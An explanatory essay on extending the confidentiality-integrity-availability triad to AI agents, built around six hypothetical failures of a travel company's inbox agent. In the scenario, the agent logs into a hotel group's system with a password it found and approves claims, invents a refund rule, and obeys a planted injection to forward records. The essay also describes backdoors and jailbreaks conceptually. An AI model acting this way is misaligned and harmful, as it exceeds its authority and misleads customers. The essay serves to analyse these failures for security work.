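# Extending Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability to Cover AI Behaviour

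## Confidentiality, integrity and availability, and six ways an AI agent can go wrong

Computer security is the practice of protecting computer systems and the information in them from people who would misuse them. Since the 1970s, practitioners have described what they protect in terms of three properties, usually called the CIA triad after their initials. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to see it. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys it improperly. Availability means that the people entitled to use it can do so when they need it.

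The triad took shape around stored records, such as payrolls, passenger lists and military files. Companies now also run AI systems that hold conversations and take actions, and these systems can do harm even if every record they touch stays secret, unaltered and available. One response is to count that harm as a loss of integrity. Another is to add further properties, such as safety (the system does not harm people or the world), alignment (it pursues the goals and respects the limits that the people legitimately in charge of it intend) or controllability (authorised people can limit, redirect or stop it while it runs). Both responses raise the harder question of whether "the system behaves correctly" can be a security property when the system learned its behaviour from data and nobody has written down in full what correct behaviour is.

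### The three properties and the words around them

In a clinic, confidentiality means that the receptionist can open a patient's file but the patient's neighbour cannot. Integrity means that the dose on a prescription stays as the doctor wrote it until a doctor changes it. Availability means that the night nurse can open the file at three in the morning.

US federal agencies take their formal definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or to an information system. Only the definition of availability mentions the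 system as well as the information. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that running programs need protection too, but it leaves them out of its rating scheme for simplicity, assuming that rating the information will already capture the worst case.

An agency considers harm to people only when it rates the impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates the impact as high if the loss could, for instance, kill someone. If none of the three properties has failed, the agency has no impact to rate, however badly someone was hurt.

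Applying these definitions requires identifying the assets and their adversaries. An asset is anything of value that deserves protection, and an adversary is someone who sets out to harm it, usually by exploiting a weakness, called a vulnerability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists assets of an AI system that include the model, its training data, the machines it runs on and the critical functions it performs. The adversaries it lists include criminals, states and malicious insiders. Assets need not be data, and *Cybersecurity* (Veale and Brown, 2020) mentions people and critical infrastructure as examples.

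All of NIST's definitions of loss except the one for availability depend on the word "unauthorised", so somebody has to state what is authorised. That statement is the security policy, which sets out who may do what to which data or system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security researchers still cite, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline does not let the reservation agent print the list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. An authorised party is a person or program that the policy allows to take the action in question, and Saltzer and Schroeder call any party that can be given such permissions a principal.

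They also defined "unauthorised" as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, and warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

Definitions of policy vary in scope. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *security policy* is "the statement of required protection for the information objects". NIST's entry for *Policy* is broader and includes rules that specify "the correct or expected behavior of an entity". Under the broader definition, a policy for an AI system could cover everything it outputs, though such a policy would be hard to write.

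The triad developed in stages. According to *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to Today* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2012), the owners of the first computers, which were rare and costly, worried mainly about reliability. Two reports on classified government computing, in 1970 and 1972, put secrecy first. Saltzer and Schroeder then sorted violations into three kinds: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. In 1987 Clark and Wilson argued that unauthorised modification was the main threat to commercial firms. A year later the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early Internet and disrupted it, drew attention to availability.

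Accounts of the triad's origin differ. Veale and Brown trace it to the late 1970s, while Cherdantseva and Hilton credit Leo, Owens and Tipton at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1986 and 1987. Cherdantseva and Hilton add that the triad was meant to convey broad goals to managers in words they would understand. It was never meant as a precise and complete definition of security, which matters when people argue over what "integrity" strictly permits.

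The triad is a set of goals and leaves the methods open. An engineer can replace passwords or encryption with another mechanism, for example, without changing the goal of confidentiality. Scholars have proposed revising the goals before. Samonas and Coss (2014), in *The CIA Strikes Back*, describe scholars who found the triad too narrow for the social side of security, but argue that a broader reading of the original three goals can cover the proposed additions.

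### Learned systems and the ways they fail

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A booking system, for example, refuses a refund after thirty days because a line of code compares two dates. A learned system's behaviour instead depends on its weights, a very large number of adjustable values in a mathematical model. During training, the model produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer to the wanted one. After enough rounds, the weights encode whatever the system can do. An engineer inspecting these billions of numbers cannot point to the one that sets the refund deadline.

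The learned systems that matter most here are language models, which take in text (the prompt) and produce text (the output). A prompt usually combines standing instructions from the operator (the organisation that deploys the system), a message from the user, and perhaps a document or email for the model to work on. The model receives all of this as one stream, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions it should follow from instructions that merely appear in the text it is working on.

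Software around the model can also provide tools, which are functions that the model calls by writing a request in an agreed form. A tool might look up a booking, send an email or pay out money. A model that uses tools and takes actions in steps towards a goal is an agent. Because an agent can act, its mistakes can include a wrong bank transfer as well as the bad text a chatbot might produce.

Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. This training makes a model less likely to comply but doesn't prevent it from doing so, and people have found several ways to bypass the training.

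A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, often by adding doctored examples to its training data, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Misalignment is the only failure in this group that needs no attacker. A misaligned system pursues goals or oversteps limits in ways that the people legitimately in charge of it did not intend.

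Writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" inconsistently. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" for an attack that gets a chatbot past its safety filters, which is a jailbreak as defined above. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, uses "jailbreak" to mean extracting information from a model.

A common convention separates security from safety by the direction of harm: security protects the system from the world, and safety protects the world from the system. Lin and colleagues use a version of it, describing early AI safety as the effort to protect humanity from powerful systems and AI security as the protection of the system from malicious outsiders. But they draw the line by intent, with unintended harm on the safety side and deliberate attack on the security side. They illustrate this with a message between two people.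 A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal that noise on the line has garbled it. It won't reveal tampering by an eavesdropper, who can alter the message and compute a matching checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Direction and intent usually classify a case the same way, but they give different answers in some of the cases below. Some bodies ignore the split, and Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 puts malicious use under safety.

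### A travel company's agent and its six failures

Suppose a travel company puts an agent in charge of its customer inbox. The agent reads messages, looks up bookings, explains the company's terms and issues refunds through a payment tool. Under company policy, customers may see only their own bookings, refunds must follow the published terms, and only staff may change those terms. Something goes wrong on six separate occasions.

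1. Backdoor. A contractor who helps to prepare the agent's training data adds some examples in which an odd phrase always precedes an approved refund. The agent works normally for months. Then requests containing the phrase start to arrive, and it approves every one of them, whatever the terms allow.
2. Prompt injection. An email that looks like a complaint also contains a line telling its reader to forward the records of other customers to an outside address. The agent processes the email and forwards the records.
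3. Jailbreak. A customer spends an hour wrapping a request in stories and hypothetical questions until the agent gives him dangerous instructions that have nothing to do with travel, and that its developer trained it to refuse.
4. Invented rule. A customer asks whether she can get her money back if she falls ill on the trip. The agent tells her that the company refunds such trips within sixty days. The company has no such rule, but she books on the strength of the answer, falls ill and claims.
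5. Exceeded authority. A manager tells the agent to clear a backlog of claims by Friday. Many of them await approval from a hotel group. In a shared folder the agent comes across a password for the hotel group's system, logs in with it and marks the claims as approved.
6. Harmful order obeyed. The company instructs the agent to tell customers whose flights were cancelled that they can have only a voucher, although the law entitles them to cash. The agent tells them so.

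### What the triad covers and what it leaves in doubt

The prompt injection fits easily within the triad. There is an asset (the customer records), an adversary (whoever sent the email) and a policy under which the recipient had no right to see the data. Confidentiality failed because the records went to someone unauthorised. Engineers may disagree about whether to blame the model for following the instruction in the email or the company for letting an agent that reads strangers' email send records anywhere, but that disagreement is about the remedy and doesn't change the loss.

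The backdoor is nearly as clear. The unauthorised change was made to the training data, and NIST's definition of a loss of integrity fits it there. On the day of a fraudulent refund nobody tampers with anything, and the weights match the developer's released file exactly. The contractor had permission to edit the data, but the change was still unauthorised because he made it against the wishes of those who controlled the data, and Saltzer and Schroeder had expected intruders of that kind. The definition fits less neatly if he instead puts the same examples on his own website and the developer collects them along with much of the rest of the web. The resulting agent would be the same, but he would have modified nobody's data without permission.

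The jailbreak also involves an adversary and a vulnerability, in the agent's trained refusals, but the loss is hard to name. The dangerous instructions were not the company's secret, the customer changed no stored record or weight, and the service stayed up for everyone else. Whoever eventually suffers from the instructions may never have heard of the travel company. Lin and colleagues treat the AI's behaviour as an asset that an attacker can manipulate, and on that view the customer did damage an asset. Someone who holds to NIST's wording can reply that integrity belongs to information, and that the harm, however grave, is the impact of a loss that has not yet been shown. The convention for separating security from safety doesn't settle the case either. The case belongs to security if judged by intent, but to both security and safety if judged by direction, since a person attacked the system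 and the system then endangered the world.

No adversary caused the agent to invent the rule. The customer asked an honest question, and the company's real terms remained unaltered in its files. Whether a false statement about unaltered records can be a loss of integrity depends on how broadly integrity is defined. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* counts accidental as well as malicious failures of integrity and requires information to stay reliable for its intended use, which seems to allow the agent's answer to count as a failure. Yet it limits cybersecurity to protection against deliberate interference, so under its definitions a plain mistake might breach integrity without being a cybersecurity matter. Veale and Brown's description of an integrity attack includes disrupting the accuracy or trustworthiness of the information being processed. The outcome here fits that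 description well enough, but there was no attack. Saltzer and Schroeder would have resisted treating the mistake as a security failure, because their definition of protection excluded features that serve only to prevent mistakes, and they thought it wrong to claim that such features provide any security.

When the agent exceeded its authority, the hotel group suffered an integrity failure, because the agent entered its system with a password it had no right to use and altered its records. The travel company's own data are intact, and nobody attacked it. The agent did clear the company's backlog, but by a route that no one had approved and, quite possibly, no one had thought to forbid. If the hotel group looks for an adversary, the only candidates are the agent and a manager who just wanted the claims done by Friday. The agent could be called a malicious insider, a type that Lin and colleagues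 list, but "malicious" would then describe a program that was trying to finish its task. There was certainly a security breach, but it remains unclear whether the agent itself had a security failure, an alignment failure, or a single failure that counts as both.

In the sixth case, nothing unauthorised happens from the company's point of view. The company controls the agent and wrote the instruction, and the agent carried it out. If "unauthorised" means contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, there is no loss under the triad when it is applied from the company's side. The deceived customers would hardly call the system secure, though they might not call it insecure either. The convention that separates safety from security also fails to cover the case when it is defined by intent. For Lin and colleagues, safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate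 attacks on the AI system, but here the company meant to mislead and nobody attacked the system. Only the cruder version, in which safety means protecting the world from the system, covers the case, and it does so by ignoring who gave the order.

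## What integrity means in computer security

Whether the invented refund rule counts as a loss of integrity depends on how integrity is defined, and computer security has never settled on a definition. The entry for *integrity* in NIST's *Glossary* contains about two dozen, many of them nearly identical. NIST tells readers not to take the *Glossary*'s entries as "official" or "preferred", apart from some that come straight from laws and regulations. In *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, Ruthberg and Polk (1989) describe a meeting at which 66 specialists spent two and a half days on the subject without agreeing on a definition. Ruthberg and Polk advise anyone who writes about integrity to state which definition they are using.

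The definitions give integrity at least three meanings: that nobody has changed the data without authority, that a system still does what it is meant to do, and that the data match the facts they describe. For most of the history of computing, nobody had to choose between them. A bank clerk who secretly adds a zero to his own balance, for example, alters a record without permission, impairs the ledger and makes the balance false. The travel company's agent can do one of these things without the others, so proposals about AI behaviour depend heavily on which meaning their authors intend. When the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that integrity is correctness, a reader who has unauthorised change in mind may think he is discussing something else.

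### Unauthorised change, intended function and agreement with the facts

Under the main definition in NIST's *data integrity* entry, data have integrity if nobody has altered them "in an unauthorized manner" in storage, during processing or in transit. If a clerk with the right permissions types in the wrong birth date, the date still has data integrity as long as nobody tampers with it. Another definition in the same entry also covers accidental change and loss, so a failing disk can breach integrity. The general definition in US law is looser. It refers to "improper" modification or destruction where NIST's security categories have "unauthorised", so an employee who is authorised to edit bookings can still breach integrity by editing one improperly. All these definitions require a breach to change or remove information, and no information was changed or lost when the agent invented its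 sixty-day rule.

Under NIST's *system integrity* entry, a system has integrity when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner" and is "free from unauthorized manipulation of the system, whether intentional or accidental". The definition therefore covers accidents, but only accidental *manipulation*. If a technician loads the wrong weights file by mistake, the agent has lost its system integrity. An older US government wording, which survives in the *System Integrity* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, is "deliberate or inadvertent unauthorized manipulation", where the adjectives clearly describe the manipulation.

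The wording leaves unclear how its two halves fit together. If they are separate conditions, the agent lost its integrity when it told a customer about a rule that didn't exist, because its function was to explain the company's terms and it failed to do so. If the second half spells out the first, "unimpaired" just means that nobody has interfered, and the agent's integrity was intact throughout even though it did its job badly. Anyone who cites this definition to bring AI errors under integrity is relying on the first reading and should say so.

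Definitions of integrity in computer security have also long included agreement with the facts. A US federal glossary of 1976 defined data integrity partly as the computer's data being the same as in the source documents. Ruthberg and Polk consider that definition outgrown, because computers had come to process and restructure data until no single source document remained to compare them with. A source document can also be wrong. NIST records a definition from satellite navigation that goes further. Integrity there is a measure of how far users can trust the correctness of the information a provider supplies, and it includes the provider's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. A false position puts a pilot in much the same danger whether an attacker or a faulty clock produced it.

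Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls this idea "correctness integrity" and distinguishes it from data integrity, which he takes to concern only whether data values stay constant. He says Internet documents should not use the term "correctness integrity" without defining it, because it is neither well known nor precise. His entry for corruption includes human error, software error and natural disaster, so he did not think damage to a system requires an adversary.

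### Biba's model

Two models from the 1970s and 1980s turned these ideas into rules that a computer or a company could enforce. Kenneth Biba developed the earlier one for the US Air Force at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and published it in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The Air Force's existing secrecy rules could not protect something like a database of interstate transport routes, which many ordinary programs need to read but almost nobody should be able to change, because military logistics would rely on it in an emergency. One secrecy label cannot express both requirements, so Biba gave integrity its own levels.

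Biba started from the dictionary definition, by which a person has integrity if she sticks to a standard, whether or not the standard is good. Likewise, a system has integrity if others can trust it to "adhere to a well-defined code of behavior", and the code is whatever its creator intended. By that test, the agent that told customers they could have only a voucher has integrity. Biba also assumed that somebody had already verified that the system behaved properly. His model protects a good system from later corruption, which he called sabotage.

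Biba illustrated sabotage with threats to a human body. An attacker can harm someone directly with a knife or indirectly by poisoning their food. People can also harm themselves, on purpose or by neglect. Biba's rules deal with outside attackers. He left self-inflicted harm to program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification.

The model divides a computer into subjects, which act (running programs, for instance), and objects, which hold information (files, for instance). Each gets an integrity level, written *il*. An object's level depends on how much damage its sabotage could do, and a subject's depends on how far its user can be trusted and on what its job needs. The best-known version, the strict integrity policy, has three rules:

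- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*. It reads at its own level or above.
- A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*. It writes at its own level or below.
- A subject *s₁* may call another subject *s₂* only if *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)*. It cannot get a more trusted program to do what it may not do itself.

From the first two rules it follows that information never climbs. Suppose a program *s* reads file *o₁* and then writes to file *o₂*. The reading rule gives *il(s) ≤ il(o₁)* and the writing rule gives *il(o₂) ≤ il(s)*, so *il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁)*. The same step works for the next program and the next file, and however long the chain, nothing at its end can have a higher level than what went in. (Noninterference, a later formal relative, requires that low inputs make no observable difference to the high part of a system.)

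MITRE's report contains less strict versions. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level drops to the object's level if that is lower: *il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))*. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keep its level, and the program itself has to check what it reads before relying on it.

### The hostile email under Biba's rules

In the prompt injection, a stranger's email got the agent to forward customer records to an outside address. We can assign a high integrity level to the published terms, the booking records and the payment tool, and a low one to an email from a stranger.

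If the agent also has a high level, the strict policy forbids it to open the email, which stops the attack but also stops the agent from serving customers. If the agent has a low level, it may read the email and, since reading upwards is allowed, the booking records. It can't alter a booking or call the payment tool, but the integrity rules permit it to send the records to an outside address, because that is a write to a low-level place. The company could prevent this by giving a high level to the tool that sends mail, but then the agent could not answer anybody.

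This is a smaller problem for Biba's model than it looks, because his rules control only what may contaminate a system. A separate set of secrecy rules has to control what may leak out of it. His model still explains the step before the confidentiality loss, in which untrustworthy text steered a highly trusted program.

The low-water mark policy does no better here. The agent starts at a high level and drops permanently to a low one when it opens its first email. The policy still allows the forwarding but blocks legitimate refunds. MITRE's report acknowledges that the policy behaves disagreeably and that a program can recover only by restarting. Restarting the agent for each message would not help, because the agent always has to read the request before issuing a refund. A variant of the policy marks anything that low-level information may have affected instead of blocking actions, but it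 would mark every refund.

The agent as the company built it is closest to the ring policy. It reads everything, keeps its privileges and has to judge for itself what to believe. Biba allowed this if someone verifies the program's checks, but the company has only the agent's training to rely on.

Training reads examples and writes weights. Strictly applied, the rules therefore also mean that if some of the examples come from the open web, the weights can have no higher level than the least trustworthy page among them, whoever releases the finished model. This prevents the doctored examples that the contractor put on his own website from shaping a high-level system, because his page is low-level data. Unfortunately, the rules treat every other page written by a stranger the same way.

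Biba's model also does not cover the invented rule. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba, explains why. A program cannot leak a secret that it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without having read any, so integrity always requires some trust in the program itself. The agent made up the sixty-day refund without reading a hostile email. In Biba's terms that is an internal threat, which he left to program verification.

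### Clark and Wilson's model

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney based their 1987 model on bookkeeping. It applies to computers the methods auditors had long used to keep accounts honest when clerks might be careless or dishonest. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints a plain summary of the model's rules by Peter Neumann and Donn Parker. Parker later argued for six elements of security instead of the triad's three.

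The model separates trusted data, such as a ledger, from untrusted data, such as what a customer types into a form. Users can change trusted data only by running particular certified programs. Each program carries out a well-formed transaction, which takes the data from one valid state to another and either finishes or has no effect. Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example. A £200 refund lowers the cash account and raises the refunds account by the same amount, and a program that crashes between the two entries must leave neither behind. If the books start out valid and every program that changes them preserves validity, they stay valid. A separate procedure verifies that the starting state is valid, for instance by balancing and reconciling the accounts. When untrusted data come in, a certified program must either validate them or reject them.

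Unlike Biba's levels, permissions specify which user may run which program on which data. The system records these permissions and logs every transaction so that an auditor can reconstruct it later. Permissions must also respect separation of duty. In purchasing, one person requests the goods, another places the order, a third confirms the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The programmer who writes the purchasing system may not use it in production.

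In a later paper, which Ruthberg and Polk summarise, Clark and Wilson defined integrity by two kinds of consistency. Data are internally consistent if all changes to them happened in a controlled way, and externally consistent if they match the real situation they describe. Suppose the travel company's ledger lists forty hotel vouchers in the safe, but the safe contains thirty-eight. The ledger can be internally consistent, with every entry authorised, balanced and logged, but the mismatch is still a failure of integrity by Clark and Wilson's definition, whether or not anyone stole the vouchers.

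External consistency therefore makes correctness part of integrity, and anyone who wants to count an AI system's errors as integrity failures can fairly cite it. But the model relies on procedures around the data and occasional checks against the world, and does not check whether each entry is true when it is made. Somebody certifies the programs in advance, and somebody occasionally compares the records with reality, for example by opening the safe and counting what is in it. Separation of duty also helps, because a payment for goods that never arrived then requires several people to collude or make the same mistake.

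To certify the travel agent as one of these programs, somebody would have to show that it always leaves valid records valid, whatever anyone writes to it, and nobody can establish that by inspecting billions of weights. At the 1989 meeting, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker presented a more modest kind of certification, in which a checker establishes only that a program stays within a stated restriction on which data it touches and how. They advised against programs with open-ended abilities, such as generating new code and then running it. An agent that bases its next action on whatever it has just read is a fairly extreme case of what they wanted to avoid.

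It makes more sense to treat the agent's requests as untrusted data. The agent proposes a refund, and an ordinary program compares the booking with the published terms and pays or refuses. The contractor's secret phrase then can't get him a refund that the terms don't allow, even if the agent behaves badly. This doesn't help the customer with the sixty-day promise, though, because the agent's answer reached her as ordinary prose, with no transaction for a program to check. The company could certify a program that pastes the relevant clause into every reply about refunds. That would make the answers correct but leave less for the language model to do.

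In 1989, people already disagreed about how far integrity should include correctness. Robert Courtney, who co-chaired the meeting, proposed that data have integrity when their quality (accuracy, timeliness, completeness and so on) at least equals what the user expected beforehand. One working group objected that this was too broad a definition of integrity, because the same test could be applied to confidentiality and availability. The group thought the idea useful and suggested calling it acceptability. Someone who doesn't want to call a chatbot's mistake a security failure could make much the same objection.

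### What someone needs before declaring a breach

To identify an unauthorised change, an investigator needs a record of the authorised state and of who was allowed to alter it. This record can be kept for a learned system's weights and instructions, just as it can for any other software. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the weights file, and the company can check its own copy against it and log every edit to the agent's standing instructions. The record is less complete for training data, because a developer who collects text from the web has no list of people authorised to write it. A record with no unauthorised changes is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave. The agent with the backdoor and the agent that made up the refund rule both pass the fingerprint test.

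Nobody can declare a loss of system integrity unless someone has stated the system's intended function. Training does not produce such a statement, so it has to come from the people who build and deploy the system. The travel company has a rough one, which is to read messages, look up bookings, explain the terms and issue refunds. That is enough to class the sixty-day answer as a failure, but it doesn't cover using a password found in a shared folder. After much argument over definitions, one of the 1989 working groups settled on a formula in which a thing *X* has a property *P* if it satisfies a specification *Y* with probability *Z*. Someone still has to write *Y*, but the formula allowed the group to speak of 95 per cent integrity, which suits a system that may answer the same question well one day and badly the next.

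An investigator needs the facts to show that an output is wrong. The company's files contain the facts about refunds, so a junior employee could check the agent's answer in a minute. But if a customer asks whether a hotel is quiet in May, there may be no record to check. The agent can't serve as that record, because its weights encode patterns from a great deal of text, some of it false, and it states invented rules as confidently as real ones. The navigation engineers' definition of integrity at least requires a warning when information is unfit to use, and the customer who relied on the sixty-day rule when she booked her trip got no warning.

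## Harmful output caused by an attacker, counted as a loss of integrity

It is now common in AI security to say that an attacker who gets an AI system to do harm has damaged its integrity, even if he never touches its files. This covers backdoors, prompt injections and jailbreaks, but not accidental errors such as the invented refund rule, because somebody must have set out to cause the harm. The terminology comes from research on spam filters and intrusion detectors, where "integrity attack" had a narrower meaning.

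### From spam filters to model behaviour

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked how an attacker might fool a program trained to recognise spam or break-ins. Their main example was an intrusion detector, which watches a network and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They defined an integrity attack as one that gets the detector to label an intrusion as normal, and an availability attack as one that causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the detector becomes useless. They also distinguished attackers who influence the detector's training from those who only probe the finished detector for gaps.

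*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) applies the scheme to spam filtering. Suppose a filter keeps retraining on new mail and looks only at which words appear. A spammer can send harmless messages that use the same words as his planned sales pitch in a different order. The filter can't tell the two apart, so once it has learned to accept the harmless messages, it lets the pitch through. Another spammer disguises his message until the filter passes it. Both are integrity attacks under the scheme, although the second changes nothing in the filter.

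Barreno and colleagues define the integrity goal as preventing attackers from reaching the system's assets, so a wrong output alone does not violate integrity. The violation occurs when something hostile gets past the classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that protects those assets. If a dishonest merchant tricks a security system into blocking a rival's web traffic, the system also makes an error, but Barreno and colleagues count this as an attack on availability. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), an integrity violation likewise gives the adversary access to the service or resource that the classifier protects.

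Other researchers started to apply the triad to the model itself. *SoK* (2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, examined learned systems in terms of all three properties. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, defines integrity attacks as those that aim to cause incorrect predictions or classifications, whatever the model guards. If an attacker alters a photograph so that a model mistakes a panda for a gibbon, that is an integrity attack in this wider sense, even though nothing hostile has got past a defence.

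The OWASP AI Exchange has widened the usage further. It is a continually revised guide to AI security from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. Its contributors have supplied 70 pages to a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act and another 70 to an international standard on AI security, so its wording could reach people who never read the guide. Its *AI Security Overview* defines security conventionally, as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. But it adds that "Modification includes manipulating the behaviour of an AI model in unwanted ways," so under this definition a person can modify a system just by talking to it.

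The Exchange sorts attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting. Deceiving harms what it calls the integrity of model behaviour. Under that heading, its table of threats lists direct prompt injection (its name for what the travel company's customer did in the jailbreak), indirect prompt injection (the hostile email) and the poisoning of training data (the contractor's doctored examples). It also lists evasion, in which an attacker crafts data, rather than instructions, to make a model decide wrongly. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* also describes evasion as damaging the integrity of model behaviour, and gives the example of a doctored traffic sign that fools a self-driving car.

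The word "deceive" fits some of these cases better than others. The contractor deceives the company, and in a way so does whoever sent the email. But the customer who got the dangerous instructions was not deceived, since he wanted them and knows how he got them.

The Exchange limits its scope to problems caused by attackers. It leaves correctness when nobody is attacking, which it calls standard correctness, to data and model engineers, and gives fabricated answers and unwanted bias as examples of problems they handle. The same false answer can therefore be a loss of integrity or an engineering defect, depending on whether an attacker caused it.

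### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind this usage has three premises:

1. The system has an intended function.
2. An attacker makes the system depart from that function.
3. Such a departure is a loss of system integrity.

If all three hold, then harmful output that an attacker causes is a loss of integrity.

The backdoor easily meets these conditions. The company wants refunds to follow its published terms, and the contractor arranged for some of them not to. The argument also covers the variant in which he puts the doctored examples on his own website for the developer to collect. That variant was awkward under NIST's definition of data integrity because he altered nobody's data without permission, but he still made the agent depart from its function. "Depart" has to mean falling short of what the company intended, not changing from its earlier behaviour, because the agent had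 the backdoor from the day it went into service.

The prompt injection meets them too. Nobody intended the agent to send customer records to strangers, and the email made it do so. Under the Exchange's scheme, the agent's behaviour lost its integrity first, and then the records lost their confidentiality. In Biba's terms, the first step was untrusted text steering a trusted program. The Exchange borrows the phrase "lethal trifecta" from Simon Willison, who writes about software, for the conditions under which manipulation turns into a leak: an attacker can get text in front of the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the model can send data out. The travel agent meets all three. If the company removed the agent's ability to write to outside addresses, the same email might still get it to try to forward the records, but the attempt would fail. There would then be no leak to report,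 but the manipulated behaviour would still be a loss of integrity to investigate.

The jailbreak is a harder case, and the first difficulty is identifying the intended function. Giving a customer dangerous instructions is not part of the agent's job, but neither is writing him a birthday poem, and hardly anybody would call it a security failure if he coaxed a poem out of the agent. The difference is that the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The function that matters here therefore comes partly from the developer, and it is a prohibition rather than one of the tasks the company gave the agent. Applying the argument to the jailbreak means counting "does not do X" as part of what a system is for.

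This definition also depends on there being an attacker. Suppose a novelist is working out a plot in which a character makes something dangerous. She sends the agent the same messages as the customer and receives the same instructions, but she doesn't intend to break anything. If integrity fails only when there is an attacker, the agent lost its integrity with the customer but not with the novelist, although the two conversations look the same in the logs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a similar grey area, in which casual users give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. The same problem exists in ordinary computing, where a clumsy user can accidentally crash a server that a saboteur would have crashed on purpose. But there an engineer can usually inspect the input and identify what was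 wrong with it.

The last premise is stronger here than for mistakes made without an attacker, which breach NIST's definition of system integrity on only one of its two readings. When an attacker causes the harmful output, the system's function is impaired and there also seems to be unauthorised manipulation, so the choice of reading no longer matters. The remaining question is whether a persuasive message counts as manipulation *of the system* or as ordinary use with a regrettable result.

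### The guardrail as a thing to protect

Qi and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can count as a security failure even if the model's answer does no harm. A security specialist, they say, can regard the guardrail (the trained refusals, along with any filters around the model) as a critical property of the system, so security has failed if an attacker can break it. They were responding to critics of jailbreak research, who often pointed out that when researchers trick a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the explanation is too naive and impractical to put anyone in more danger.

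They call this "the abstract integrity property of the guardrail itself" and say that research on attacking and defending guardrails can proceed as a self-contained contest. They also think this research is good preparation, because they were considering answers from the models of early 2024 and expected the hazards to grow as models became more powerful. In their account, an adversary first causes a security failure, and any harm to the outside world that follows is a matter of safety. Under this division, someone can report a bad answer as a security failure without waiting to see whether it hurts anybody.

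People treat locks the same way. A bank whose vault opens to any key has a security problem even if the vault is empty and no money has been stolen.

The comparison also exposes a weakness, because people care about vault locks for what vaults usually contain, and a model can have guardrails that protect very little. The travel company might instruct its agent never to discuss a competitor's prices. By the same reasoning, a customer who talks the agent into comparing two package holidays would be an attacker who had damaged the system's integrity. Qi and colleagues can avoid this because they speak of a *critical* property, but then somebody has to decide which guardrails are critical, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what harm their failure would cause. Their argument about preparing for stronger models also rests on future harm. So they have shown that a guardrail can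 matter on an occasion when its failure does no damage, but not that it matters independently of damage.

The Exchange leaves the decision to whoever runs the system, since it holds that the answer depends on context. For example, an operator may or may not mind if a user tries to make the model say something offensive and is then offended, or if users can get a recipe for poison that many other AI systems would also give them. This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' position, because an operator can agree that a jailbreak breaches the integrity of model behaviour and still decide that this particular breach is not worth preventing.

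Someone who holds to the older sense of integrity can make three objections, all of which rest on plain facts about the jailbreak.

No stored data changed, so if integrity belongs only to data, there was no loss of integrity. This objection is much weaker if systems can also lose integrity. Barreno and colleagues had already classed a spammer who disguises his message to get past a filter as an integrity attacker, even though the filter itself does not change. But that spammer reached the inbox that the filter protected, and an objector can fairly ask what the travel company's customer reached.

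The user was authorised to write to the agent, because the company had invited its customers to do so. But permission to use a system isn't permission to obtain everything it can be made to produce. A passenger who persuades an airline clerk to print the passenger list was allowed to stand at the counter, but not to have the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that an intruder may be a legitimate user applies here. However, the airline can point to a rule about passenger lists, whereas the agent has a trained tendency to refuse some things, which fails under some kinds of pressure, and the customer may have seen no rule. The Exchange describes large language models as offering "an unstable, undocumented interface with an unclear set of policies".

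The attacker's messages were all valid input. In a conventional attack on a website, someone types a database command into a box meant for a surname. A program can reject it because surnames don't contain commands, and even after a successful attack an investigator can point to the offending characters. The Exchange contrasts this with evasion, in which the inputs are valid in both form and meaning and the attacker exploits what the model has learned. Jailbreaks are similar, because the agent's message box accepts any English, including stories and hypothetical questions. An investigator would find only a sequence of well-formed messages that led to output the developer did not want.

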